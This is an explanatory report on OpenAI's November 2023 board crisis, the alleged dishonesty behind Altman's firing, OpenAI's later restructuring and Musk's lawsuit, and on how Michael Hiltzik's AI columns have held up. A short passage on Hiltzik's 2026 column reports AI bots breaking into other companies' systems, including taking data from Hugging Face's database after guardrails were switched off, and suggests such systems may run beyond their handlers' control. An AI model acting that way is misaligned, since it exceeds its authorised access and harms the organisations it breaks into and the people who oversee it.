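# Michael Hiltzik on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis and Sam Altman

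## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and who is Michael Hiltzik?

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him were leaving the board. Michael Hiltzik, a business columnist at the Los Angeles Times, is sceptical of much of what Altman and OpenAI say about artificial intelligence (AI), though he is not known to have written a column about the firing.

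### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated goal was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely and for everyone's benefit. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The founders had considered a government project and an ordinary startup. Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* that they chose a charity because they did not want a single for-profit company to control such a technology. They set out to raise $1 billion, but by 2019 it was clear that even that would not pay for the computing power they wanted.

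Their answer was a capped-profit subsidiary, a company that could take outside investment but limited what investors could earn from it. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their stake (OpenAI, 2019), so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap belonged to the charity. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors and employees had to agree in writing that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could own a stake at a time, and those who did could not vote where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

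Unlike most company boards, which look after the shareholders, OpenAI's board had a safety mandate, which required it to put safe AI that benefits humanity ahead of returns to investors. The board could dismiss the chief executive if it thought the mission required that.

Microsoft was the largest investor. It had agreed earlier in 2023 to put in $10 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Five days of chaos*, yet it held only a minority stake in the subsidiary and had no seat on the board. Employees had money at stake too. That autumn OpenAI was preparing a share sale at a price that valued the business at $86 billion, and a crisis at the top could sink it. (The business has since become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally bound to weigh a stated public purpose along with its owners' interests; OpenAI's *Our structure* dates the change to October 2025.)

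### Friday to Wednesday

Three directors left the board during 2023 and were not replaced, leaving six. Altman, the president and chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. Sutskever and the three outsiders made a majority of four.

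The board voted to remove Altman on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Altman found out on a video call around noon on Friday 17 November, shortly before the public did. OpenAI (2023) announced that a board review had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the directors in doing their job. It gave no other reason and no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to remain an employee. He quit within hours, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023), and three senior researchers also resigned.

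On **Saturday 18 November**, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that there had been no malfeasance. Investors were already working to bring Altman back. The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign and let him return, then let the deadline for a deal pass.

Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday 19 November to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive two days earlier, wanted to rehire them both. The board instead replaced her with a second interim chief, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch.

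By **Monday 20 November** Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team and offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. In an open letter, staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The job offers made this threat credible. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 700 signatures, and Newton reported that more than 95 percent of employees had signed. Both fit the fuller count of 745 out of about 770, or 97 percent. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing on Thursday, signed the letter and publicly apologised for his role.

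Talks continued through **Tuesday 21 November**, and late that evening in California OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Accounts give both that date and **Wednesday 22 November** because it was already Wednesday on the East Coast. D'Angelo kept his seat on the new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became its chairman, and the former US Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers took the third seat. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at this point, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

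The board had given the staff almost no reasons for firing Altman, so the letter shouldn't be read as their verdict on those reasons. Toner later said on the podcast The TED AI Show that employees had heard that either Altman came back immediately or the company would be destroyed. She said some were about to make a lot of money from the share sale, and others were afraid of what Altman would do to people who opposed him. Toner had been on the losing side and had a strong motive to discount the letter, but Sutskever gave a similar explanation for signing it. He testified in 2026 that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

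### Safety, or trust?

Many outsiders at first assumed that the board had fired Altman because OpenAI was moving too fast. Newton laid out the case for this view on the Monday after the firing. Sutskever had told employees that the removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Eleven days before the firing, OpenAI had launched custom chatbots, an early step towards AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, and the launch had reportedly infuriated Sutskever. Altman was also trying to raise billions for a separate chip company, which might have sped up AI development everywhere. Within days there were press reports of a research breakthrough, codenamed Q*, that had supposedly alarmed the board.

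This is circumstantial, and people who had spoken to the directors contradicted it almost immediately. In a memo that Axios published in full in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023), Lightcap ruled out any cause in the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Shear wrote the next day that no "specific disagreement on safety" was behind the decision.

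Lightcap's and Shear's denials are weaker evidence than Toner's. Lightcap was not a director. He said the firing had surprised him, and he was passing on what the board had told executives, in a message meant to calm a frightened staff. By Sunday he was reportedly pressing for a new board. Shear had only just arrived. Toner cast one of the four votes to fire Altman, and *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she too rejected the idea that a technical advance had scared the board.

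In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She said the directors learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released in November 2022. Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In October 2023, after she had co-written a paper that treated OpenAI's rival Anthropic more favourably than OpenAI, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board, she said. That same month, two executives told the board about what they called psychological abuse and sent screenshots to support their complaints. Toner said Altman always had an innocent explanation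 for any single incident, but together the incidents persuaded all four directors that they could no longer believe him.

Later reporting described several of these incidents in more detail. According to Hagey's 2025 account, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not mention this to the directors. In *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's reporting, Zvi Mowshowitz considered a third incident the most serious. Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board, but McCauley had not said so.

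Sutskever had been collecting his own material. In an October 2025 deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he confirmed that he had sent a 52-page memo only to the independent directors. The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*, described his evidence as about 70 pages, mostly internal messages. It found a long series of alleged deceptions, each easy to dismiss on its own, but no single conclusive piece of evidence.

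Several of the people involved gave evidence in the spring of 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, came to trial. Sutskever confirmed having written in a document that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). According to Republic World, he had prepared the document at the board's request and had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. Murati complained that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

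The evidence for a loss of trust is much stronger than the evidence for a quarrel over speed. It comes from three people who worked closely with Altman, and some of it dates from before the firing. Mowshowitz calls the safety story a false narrative spread by Altman's allies. He seems right about the breakthrough rumours, but his general claim seems too strong, because some of the alleged deceptions were about safety reviews. A board that relies on the chief executive for most of what it knows cannot judge whether the company is building AI safely if it doubts his word. Four days after the firing, Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) reported similar reasoning among the directors, who felt unable to fulfil their safety role under a chief executive they did not trust. It also reported that no sudden leap in capability lay behind the decision. Lightcap and Shear could therefore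 be right that no particular safety dispute set off the firing, even if the safety mandate explains why the directors thought candour important enough to risk a crisis.

The case against Altman warrants caution because his accusers were parties to the conflict. Sutskever also had a grievance, because Altman had promised control of OpenAI's research direction both to him and to a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, and had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023. Altman denies the central charge. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he attributed part of the conflict to misunderstandings.

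No official process has settled the matter either. The law firm WilmerHale, which carried out the investigation Altman had agreed to, concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. That finding does not establish that he had been candid, and OpenAI released no written report against which to check it. The Musk trial ended in May 2026, when the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late and the judge accepted the verdict, as reported in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not have to decide whether Altman had been honest with his directors.

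### Michael Hiltzik

Hiltzik has worked for the Los Angeles Times for more than forty years. His website lists jobs there as a financial and political writer, investigative reporter, technology writer and editor, and correspondent in Africa and Russia. His author page at the newspaper shows business columns on subjects including tariffs, Boeing, Social Security and vaccines. He and his colleague Chuck Philips shared the 1999 Pulitzer Prize for articles on corruption in the entertainment industry, including a music-industry charity that passed on very little of the money it raised. In 2004 he won a Gerald Loeb Award, a prize for business journalism, for his commentary.

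Several of his books are about costly technology and the people who paid for it. *Dealers of Lightning* (1999) is a history of Xerox PARC, the California laboratory where the photocopier company's researchers developed much of what became the personal computer. Xerox let other firms make most of the money from it. He has also written about the Hoover Dam, the railroad barons and, in *Big Science* (2015), the physicist Ernest Lawrence and the rise of research on an industrial and military scale. He writes about AI as a business reporter and historian, not as an engineer. His columns on AI are mostly about hype, meaning claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence, and about the danger of a bubble, in which investors pay more for AI than its future earnings will justify.

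## What did Hiltzik and other Los Angeles Times commentators say about the crisis?

No writing by Hiltzik has turned up on the firing, the board's conduct, Microsoft's part in Altman's return, Elon Musk's lawsuit or OpenAI's later restructuring. The Los Angeles Times published commentary on the crisis by Brian Merchant, then its technology columnist, and by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Hiltzik came closest to the subject three years later, in a column about AI systems that had hacked into other companies.

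Several such break-ins had come to light by October 2026. Two researchers, one formerly and one still at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had also warned publicly that AI might kill everyone within about ten years. Hiltzik (2026) replied in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* that "it's the humans, not the machines, you should be worried about".

Hiltzik's main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in which OpenAI's bots took information from the platform's database. He says this happened because OpenAI had switched off guardrails that would have prevented it, to see what would happen without them. He writes that other break-ins seem to have happened because managers left the systems running unattended. He cites Michael Vermeer, a security specialist at the Rand Corporation, who calls extinction forecasts prophecies because they rest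 on untestable assumptions. He also quotes the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who blames the people who failed to make the tests safe. Hiltzik thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from harm the industry is already doing, such as job losses and the environmental damage from data centres.

Hiltzik is persuasive about who is to blame, since a company that turns off a safeguard is responsible for the result. But he also claims that the systems are still under their handlers' control, which doesn't follow, because people can be responsible for starting something they then can't stop.

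Hiltzik's argument implies that the people who run OpenAI need oversight, which was the nonprofit board's job in 2023. It doesn't settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman. Someone who agreed with Hiltzik about the break-ins could still think the directors bungled the firing and left Altman with less oversight than before.

### Two readings in the Los Angeles Times

Merchant's column came out on Monday 20 November 2023, after Microsoft had hired Altman but before the board gave in. Its title, *OpenAI's board had safety concerns. Big Tech obliterated them in 48 hours*, sums up the argument.

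Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), in *OpenAI's drama marks a new and scary era in artificial intelligence*, wrote a week after Altman's return that it confirmed the future of AI was "firmly in the hands of people focused on speed and profits". They traced this to the way Silicon Valley funds new companies, with venture capitalists putting most of their money into whatever grows fastest, even if it makes huge losses and does a lot of damage to society. OpenAI didn't need venture capitalists because Microsoft had committed $10 billion. Microsoft's executives spent the crisis hiring people and promising them money.

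The two economists also blamed an outlook they saw in the investor Marc Andreessen, an admirer of Altman. Andreessen's manifesto, published the month before, claimed that technology could solve any real-world problem. The economists expected OpenAI's new board, led by Bret Taylor, to be more willing to let the company grow as fast as possible.

Neither piece had much evidence about the directors' motives. Acemoglu and Johnson admitted that the truth might never come out, but thought the directors were most likely alarmed by Altman's rush to commercialize. Later evidence points mainly to a loss of trust in Altman, though some of what he allegedly misreported concerned safety reviews. But Sutskever said at the time that the firing was "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", according to a timeline of the crisis in the newsletter Read Max.

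There had also been a long dispute over who should join the board. TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises a technology talk show, says that Toner and McCauley felt they lacked the technical depth to judge how risky OpenAI's models were. The board wanted to add people who worked on AI safety, and Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked them. This summary is weaker evidence than sworn testimony, but if it is accurate, the directors were worried about whether they could carry out their safety mandate at all. Merchant's phrase "safety concerns" fairly describes that worry, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that a product was dangerous.

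The safety explanation also helped Altman's side. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an online summary, Chris Lehane, who was advising Altman on crisis communications, portrayed the directors as effective altruists who had staged a coup, and wanted a forceful social media campaign against them. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Describing the directors as safety zealots made it easier to ignore their complaints about Altman's honesty.

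### Why did the board give in?

The board had strong formal powers. Less than two months before the firing, Platformer's Casey Newton asked Toner on stage whether she would really use her power to stop OpenAI from building AGI, and she avoided answering. Altman had told Bloomberg in June, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* quotes that remark alongside a reply from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who warns that AI could threaten humanity's existence: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

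*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* explains that the investors had no legal way to overrule the directors, because they had accepted the nonprofit's control when they invested. The three outside directors still had a majority after Sutskever changed his mind, since Altman and Brockman were no longer on the board. They could have kept refusing, but they would have controlled a company with almost no staff.

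Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, put a planned investment on hold and signalled that it would go ahead only if Altman came back, according to the summary that describes Lehane's campaign. Meanwhile, Altman set up what he called a "government-in-exile" at his San Francisco house and spent more than twelve hours a day on calls, according to the New Yorker investigation that Mowshowitz quotes.

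This pressure alone did not persuade the board, which resisted all weekend, even after its own interim chief executive had sided with Altman. Merchant's figure of 48 hours is therefore about two days too short. On Monday, Microsoft offered the staff jobs, and the staff threatened in a letter to accept them. The letter appears to have been decisive, and the directors gave in a day later.

Some employees may have signed that letter partly for money. TBPN Digest counts nearly 800 employees who stood to profit from the planned share sale. According to a 2025 account quoted on Slashdot, some feared losing the chance to sell equity worth millions of dollars. If the staff had carried out their threat to leave for Microsoft, their OpenAI shares would have lost most of their value, so anyone who hoped to sell needed the board to back down first.

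But nobody has shown that most of the signatories were thinking of their shares. Employees with no shares to sell would also have had reason to sign if they liked Altman or feared that the company would collapse. These motives are hard to separate because any employee could have had all of them.

Microsoft's legal position was weaker than its $10 billion investment might suggest. It owned a minority stake in one company, and the nonprofit board governed the company that owned the majority. ABC 17 News' *How OpenAI so royally screwed up the Sam Altman firing* relayed reports that Microsoft now wanted a board seat. The new three-member board had no seat for Microsoft, but Microsoft had already helped to reverse the old board's most important decision, the firing of Altman.

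Microsoft could give OpenAI's people somewhere else to work, with enough money and computing power to carry on. Its job offers let the staff threaten to move as a group, when resigning would otherwise have meant months of uncertainty and perhaps the end of the research. Microsoft also stood to do well whether it got its partner back or hired the partner's employees. *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, a newsletter essay written while Altman still seemed bound for Microsoft, judged that Nadella might have partly saved OpenAI from itself and improved Microsoft's position too.

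Merchant was mostly right about power, though he gave the employees too little credit or blame. "Big Tech" here meant one company, and its offer mattered because hundreds of employees were willing to accept it.

### The board's silence

Another explanation puts more of the blame on the directors. They had fired a popular chief executive, surprised their most powerful ally and told the staff almost nothing. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that at one meeting, Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes. The Slashdot account describes "a lack of clarity from the board about their reasons" and says that Sutskever, faced with the possible end of OpenAI, began pleading with the other directors to reconsider.

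When Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, Axios' *AI's destiny* (2024) pointed out that the directors who fired him had still not told their story in full. Toner gave her long interview two months later, too late to affect the outcome.

The directors may have kept quiet because much of what they knew came from people who still worked for Altman. Murati, for one, has said that she gave Altman critical feedback directly and shared it with the directors when they asked. When The New York Times later reported that she had played a "pivotal role" in the firing, she accused the old board of trying to make her a scapegoat. A fuller statement on the Friday might have exposed her and others while they still worked for Altman, or shortly before they did again.

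An explanation might have saved the board, even without persuading everyone. Some staff might have remained unconvinced, because the evidence was a long series of incidents, each of which Altman could explain away. But the threat to leave worked because nearly all the staff joined it, and a few hundred people with doubts about Altman would have weakened it badly. The letter was easy to sign because the directors had stayed silent, and Microsoft's offer made it dangerous to the board. Merchant and the two economists wrote about Microsoft's role and had much less to say about the directors' silence.

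*Scientific American's OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* was harsher, concluding that the nonprofit had proved "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, took the same view in a January 2024 letter quoted by Insurance Journal (2024), writing that "for-profit interests defeated non-profit considerations". He argued that if the business now controlled the charity, the charity had to be dissolved, and California law would then require its assets to go to another charity with similar purposes.

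### The 2025 restructuring

California did not dissolve the charity. OpenAI had planned to remove the business from the nonprofit's control but dropped the plan in May 2025. Taylor said in OpenAI's announcement that the board had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

When the business became a public benefit corporation that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Microsoft said it held roughly 27 percent. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so voting power doesn't match the ownership stakes.

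In a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) argued that its founders had chosen a charity because they thought it the best vehicle for the mission, and that it had since adapted its structure so that it could pursue that mission against rivals interested in private gain. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a critical commentary on the letter, concluded that OpenAI really feared anything that slowed its fundraising. These accounts are compatible, because a company that believes it has to be at the frontier to make AI safe will treat a shortage of money as a threat to its mission. This makes OpenAI's argument hard to check from outside.

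The change also altered what the charity could earn. Under the old cap, if a $10 million stake from the first round had earned $3 billion, the charity would have received $2 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor keeps all $3 billion. In return, the foundation owns a large block of stock and doesn't have to wait for investors to reach their caps. Public Notice's *Musk aims to kneecap OpenAI with Altman trollsuit* puts OpenAI's value in 2026 at $850 billion. At that value, a 26 percent stake would be worth about $220 billion, if later fundraising had not diluted it. The charity is better off if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but it may be much worse off if AGI produces wealth on the scale the founders had in mind when they invented the cap.

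The critics were more worried about control. Experts and advocates who spoke to CalMatters for *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) saw many ways the for-profit company could still end up in charge, and important gaps in what the public knew about the safeguards. Nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect, so they would mostly be supervising themselves.

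Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) said that the board could in theory fire Altman again, but that he had made this extremely unlikely because the nonprofit board was now much more tightly under his control. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, also saw little chance of another dramatic firing. She described the new directors as putting more pressure on the company to deliver returns to investors.

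That is close to what Acemoglu and Johnson had predicted. Tech Brew, reporting on The New Yorker's investigation, adds that OpenAI has closed most of its safety teams. But the economists left out the state governments when they claimed that people focused on speed and profit were firmly in control. In 2025 two attorneys general, who could act without help from anyone at OpenAI, helped keep the nonprofit in charge, at least on paper.

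### Musk's lawsuit

Musk took a version of the critics' case to a jury in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He alleged that Altman and other leaders, backed by billions of dollars from Microsoft, had enriched themselves by abandoning OpenAI's principles. Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports his claim that they had duped him into donating $38 million and then teamed up with Microsoft to "steal a charity". He valued his share at $134 billion, about 3,500 times what he had given. Three weeks before the trial, he asked for the money to go back to the charity instead of to him.

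OpenAI and Altman accused Musk of harassment, according to Bloomberg's *Musk and Altman Head to Trial in Feud Over Future of OpenAI* (2026). Musk's motives were open to doubt, since he runs a competing AI company and would have gained from OpenAI's defeat. Semafor made the best argument against the idea of a theft, which is that the charity has vastly more resources than when Musk left, and only because OpenAI set up a business. If it had kept its original nonprofit form, it might have stayed faithful to its purpose but become irrelevant.

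This is a good answer to the charge that someone took the charity's money. It is a weaker answer to Public Citizen's complaint about who was in charge, because a charity can lose control of a business that has made it very rich.

The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. Bonta's approval of the restructuring remains the closest thing to an official answer.

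## What has Hiltzik said about the claims of Altman and OpenAI, and has it held up?

Two claims in Hiltzik's AI columns can be checked against later events. He was wrong that AI had hit a wall by August 2025. He also claimed that investors have put more money into AI than its earnings will repay. OpenAI's losses support that claim, but the crash he told readers to prepare for had not come by early December 2026.

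### Warnings about hype, 2022 to 2024

In *The artificial intelligence field is infected with hype*, Hiltzik (2022) described how promoters extrapolate from something a machine can already do to a limitless future, as though every problem in between will solve itself. His example was a Tesla event in September 2022, where a humanoid robot walked gingerly and waved its arms, and Elon Musk told the audience that it meant "a future of abundance". The column came out the month before ChatGPT and mentions neither OpenAI nor Altman.

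His best example was a study that claimed software and people gave student essays similar grades. National newspapers repeated the claim. Les Perelman of MIT then built a program that generated gibberish essays, and showed that grading software couldn't tell them from cogent writing. Hiltzik also drew on a checklist by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of 18 common faults in AI journalism. They warned against articles that quote only a company's spokespeople or the researchers who built the tool. Kapoor told him that claims of AI breakthroughs attract investors as the label "dot-com" did around 2000.

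Hiltzik's advice about sources is still good, but some of his technical scepticism is out of date. Following Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, he told readers to distrust claims that AI had composed software, because it lacked the specifications that make a program work. By January 2026 he was passing on a recommendation to build bots specialised for coding.

In a 2023 column, Hiltzik grouped chatbots with dot-com companies, cryptocurrency and the metaverse. By September 2024 he thought investors were starting to have doubts. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, had just lost $279 billion in market value in a day, then a record for any US stock. Hiltzik (2024), in *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble*, linked the fall to businesses that had found little use for the AI they bought. He cited a Goldman Sachs report that technology companies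 and others would spend over $1 trillion on AI, "with so far little to show for it". He also cited Daron Acemoglu, one of the two economists who had written about the OpenAI crisis for the same newspaper. Acemoglu forecast that AI would add only about 1 percent to US economic output over ten years.

The evidence about usefulness was mixed. In a British study of 1,020 mammogram results, human experts found 18 cancers that an AI system had missed, and the system found two that the experts had missed. The system did badly, but the study tested only one system at one task. Hiltzik also reported that people using OpenAI's most advanced model did 23 percent worse than a control group at business problem solving, according to Boston Consulting Group. But the consultants added that it was hard to tell when the tool was a good fit, which implies that it suited some work. An executive told the Wall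 Street Journal that an AI summary of old earnings calls was 60 percent right. Hiltzik called such a system "plainly worthless", but its usefulness depends on how easily someone can catch the mistakes.

The fall in Nvidia's shares turned out to mean little. By November 2025 the company was worth about four times as much as two years earlier, according to Michigan Public's *Here's why concerns about an AI bubble are bigger than ever* (2025).

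Hiltzik also has a personal grievance against the industry. Meta trained its LLaMA model on a database of 200,000 books, including his, and did not pay him.

### GPT-5 and Sam Altman

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Two weeks later, in *Say farewell to AI bubble, prepare for the crash*, Hiltzik (2025) called it "a bust". He wrote that it was less user-friendly and in many ways less capable than OpenAI's earlier models, made the same laughable mistakes, and was no better or even worse at mathematics. He also criticised Altman by name, writing that GPT-5 was "not at all the advance" that OpenAI and its chief executive had been talking up.

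The expert he quoted was Alex Hanna, who had written *The AI Con* with Bender. Hanna said that people had expected exponential growth, but "We're hitting a wall." Hiltzik was a little more careful, writing that *perceptions* of AI's relentless march had come to a halt. But he called Hanna's book indispensable and quoted the verdict without giving readers any reason to doubt it.

Altman had already conceded part of this. Three days before the column appeared in print, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that users had objected to the new model's colder manner and that OpenAI had brought back the older GPT-4o for them. This supports Hiltzik's charge that GPT-5 was less user-friendly. It doesn't show that the model was less capable, because people may prefer a warmer chatbot even when it is less capable.

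Altman also accepted that AI might be in a bubble, even as he planned to spend trillions of dollars on data centres. According to The American Prospect (2025), he compared the situation to the dot-com crash and assured people that the next model, GPT-6, would be the one to meet expectations. He and Hiltzik therefore had similar views on the bubble but differed over what OpenAI's next models would be able to do.

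Hiltzik is not known to have written about Altman's public manner. The phrase "relentless showman" comes from another sceptic, the AI scientist Gary Marcus. In *Sam Altman and the day Nvidia’s meteoric rise came to an end*, Marcus quotes Altman's January 2025 claim that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". Hiltzik accuses Altman of overselling a product. The board's 2023 complaint that Altman had not been candid with his own directors is more serious and needs different evidence, because a chief executive can oversell a product while sincerely believing in it.

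### AI did not hit a wall

Mathematics is a good test because Hiltzik singled it out. The research group Epoch AI runs a benchmark of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* It also solved the last problem in the set that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it had become too easy to measure further progress.

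Progress did not stop, as scores on a mathematics benchmark rose from 5 percent to almost 98 percent in 14 months. The benchmark doesn't measure how well GPT-6 diagnoses illness or answers customers, but the rise rules out Hanna's claim of a wall facing the whole field. Altman had promised that GPT-6 would deliver where GPT-5 had not, and in mathematics it did. Hiltzik could fairly call one product a disappointment, but it was poor evidence about later ones.

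Hiltzik had dismissed a technology too early before. In January 2024, six weeks after Altman returned to OpenAI, Hiltzik (2024) wrote in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* that sceptics about driverless taxis had been "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered them off the streets of San Francisco and other cities. Two years later, he argued against the taxis by citing a power cut that had stranded much of the robotaxi company Waymo's fleet in San Francisco. He was right that the cars needed human help, but by then a large fleet was in service.

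That second column, Hiltzik's *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars*, relies on Rodney Brooks, a robot designer who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Brooks says chatbots make things up because a language model learns which word is most likely to come next, given the question and the words it has produced so far. The result sounds like an answer, whether or not it is accurate. Brooks says "More training doesn't make things better necessarily," so he wants developers to build models for particular jobs and put guardrails around them.

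This explains the mistakes but doesn't limit what such a model can do. A system that picks likely words will solve a hard mathematics problem if those words are the right ones. GPT-6's score shows that this can happen on problems almost no model could solve a year earlier.

In March 2026 Hiltzik wrote about two court cases involving AI. The Supreme Court had declined to hear the case of Stephen Thaler, who wanted copyright for a picture that he said his AI system had made by itself. This left in place a ruling that an author must be human. In the other case, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, were not confidential as talks with a lawyer are. In *In two new court cases, judges find that AI does not have human intelligence*, Hiltzik concluded that the bots are machines and that nobody should portray them as thinking creatures.

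The rulings are about legal status and reveal little about AI's ability. A law that reserves copyright for people would exclude a machine even if it painted better than any artist. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a licensed attorney and that Anthropic's terms let the company disclose what users type. Both reasons would also apply to a chatbot that knew more law than the defendant's lawyers.

### Has investment outrun earnings?

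Hiltzik's claim about profits has held up better. In August 2025 he wrote that investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI labs, none of which had turned a profit. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but still had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026).

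Growth may also have slowed. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026) put annualized revenue, the current rate of sales projected over a year, at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing", and two months is too short a period to establish a trend. But it has planned its spending around enormous revenue growth. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Real. But OpenAI Might Still Fail* says OpenAI had committed $1.4 trillion to data centres and related infrastructure, equal to 28 years of revenue at the November rate. The same essay cites reports that OpenAI expected to burn more than $40 billion in 2028 and to make a profit by 2030.

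The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites an estimate by the consultants Bain & Co. that the industry needs about $2 trillion in annual AI revenue by 2030 to earn a return on its planned investments. That is 40 times OpenAI's current annual revenue.

The best evidence against Hiltzik is Nvidia, which he compared to Intel, the chipmaker that helped prop up the stock market in the 1990s. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, and its net income was $65.3 billion, according to *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026). That is a profit of about 56 cents on every dollar of sales. Investors also still have confidence in OpenAI. Nine months after Hiltzik's column, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company was on track for one of the largest stock offerings in history.

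Nvidia's results prove that companies are buying chips, but not that the chips earn enough to cover their cost, because Nvidia gets paid whether or not its customers make money. Some of the demand is also circular. Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025), in *Dizzying deal delirium*, pointed to Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which needs huge amounts of computing power. If OpenAI spends that money renting Nvidia's chips from a cloud company, and the cloud company orders more chips, Nvidia's investment comes back to it as sales.

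Nvidia acknowledged some of this dependence in 2026, when it told investors that one AI company had contributed "a meaningful amount" of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. *The OpenAI Bubble*, from the critical newsletter Where's Your Ed At, identifies the company as OpenAI, which pays for its computing largely with investors' money. Nvidia's wording is too vague for outsiders to tell how much of its growth depends on those investors. Nvidia also sells to technology companies that each spend $72 billion to $125 billion a year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), and the largest can draw on profits from other businesses.

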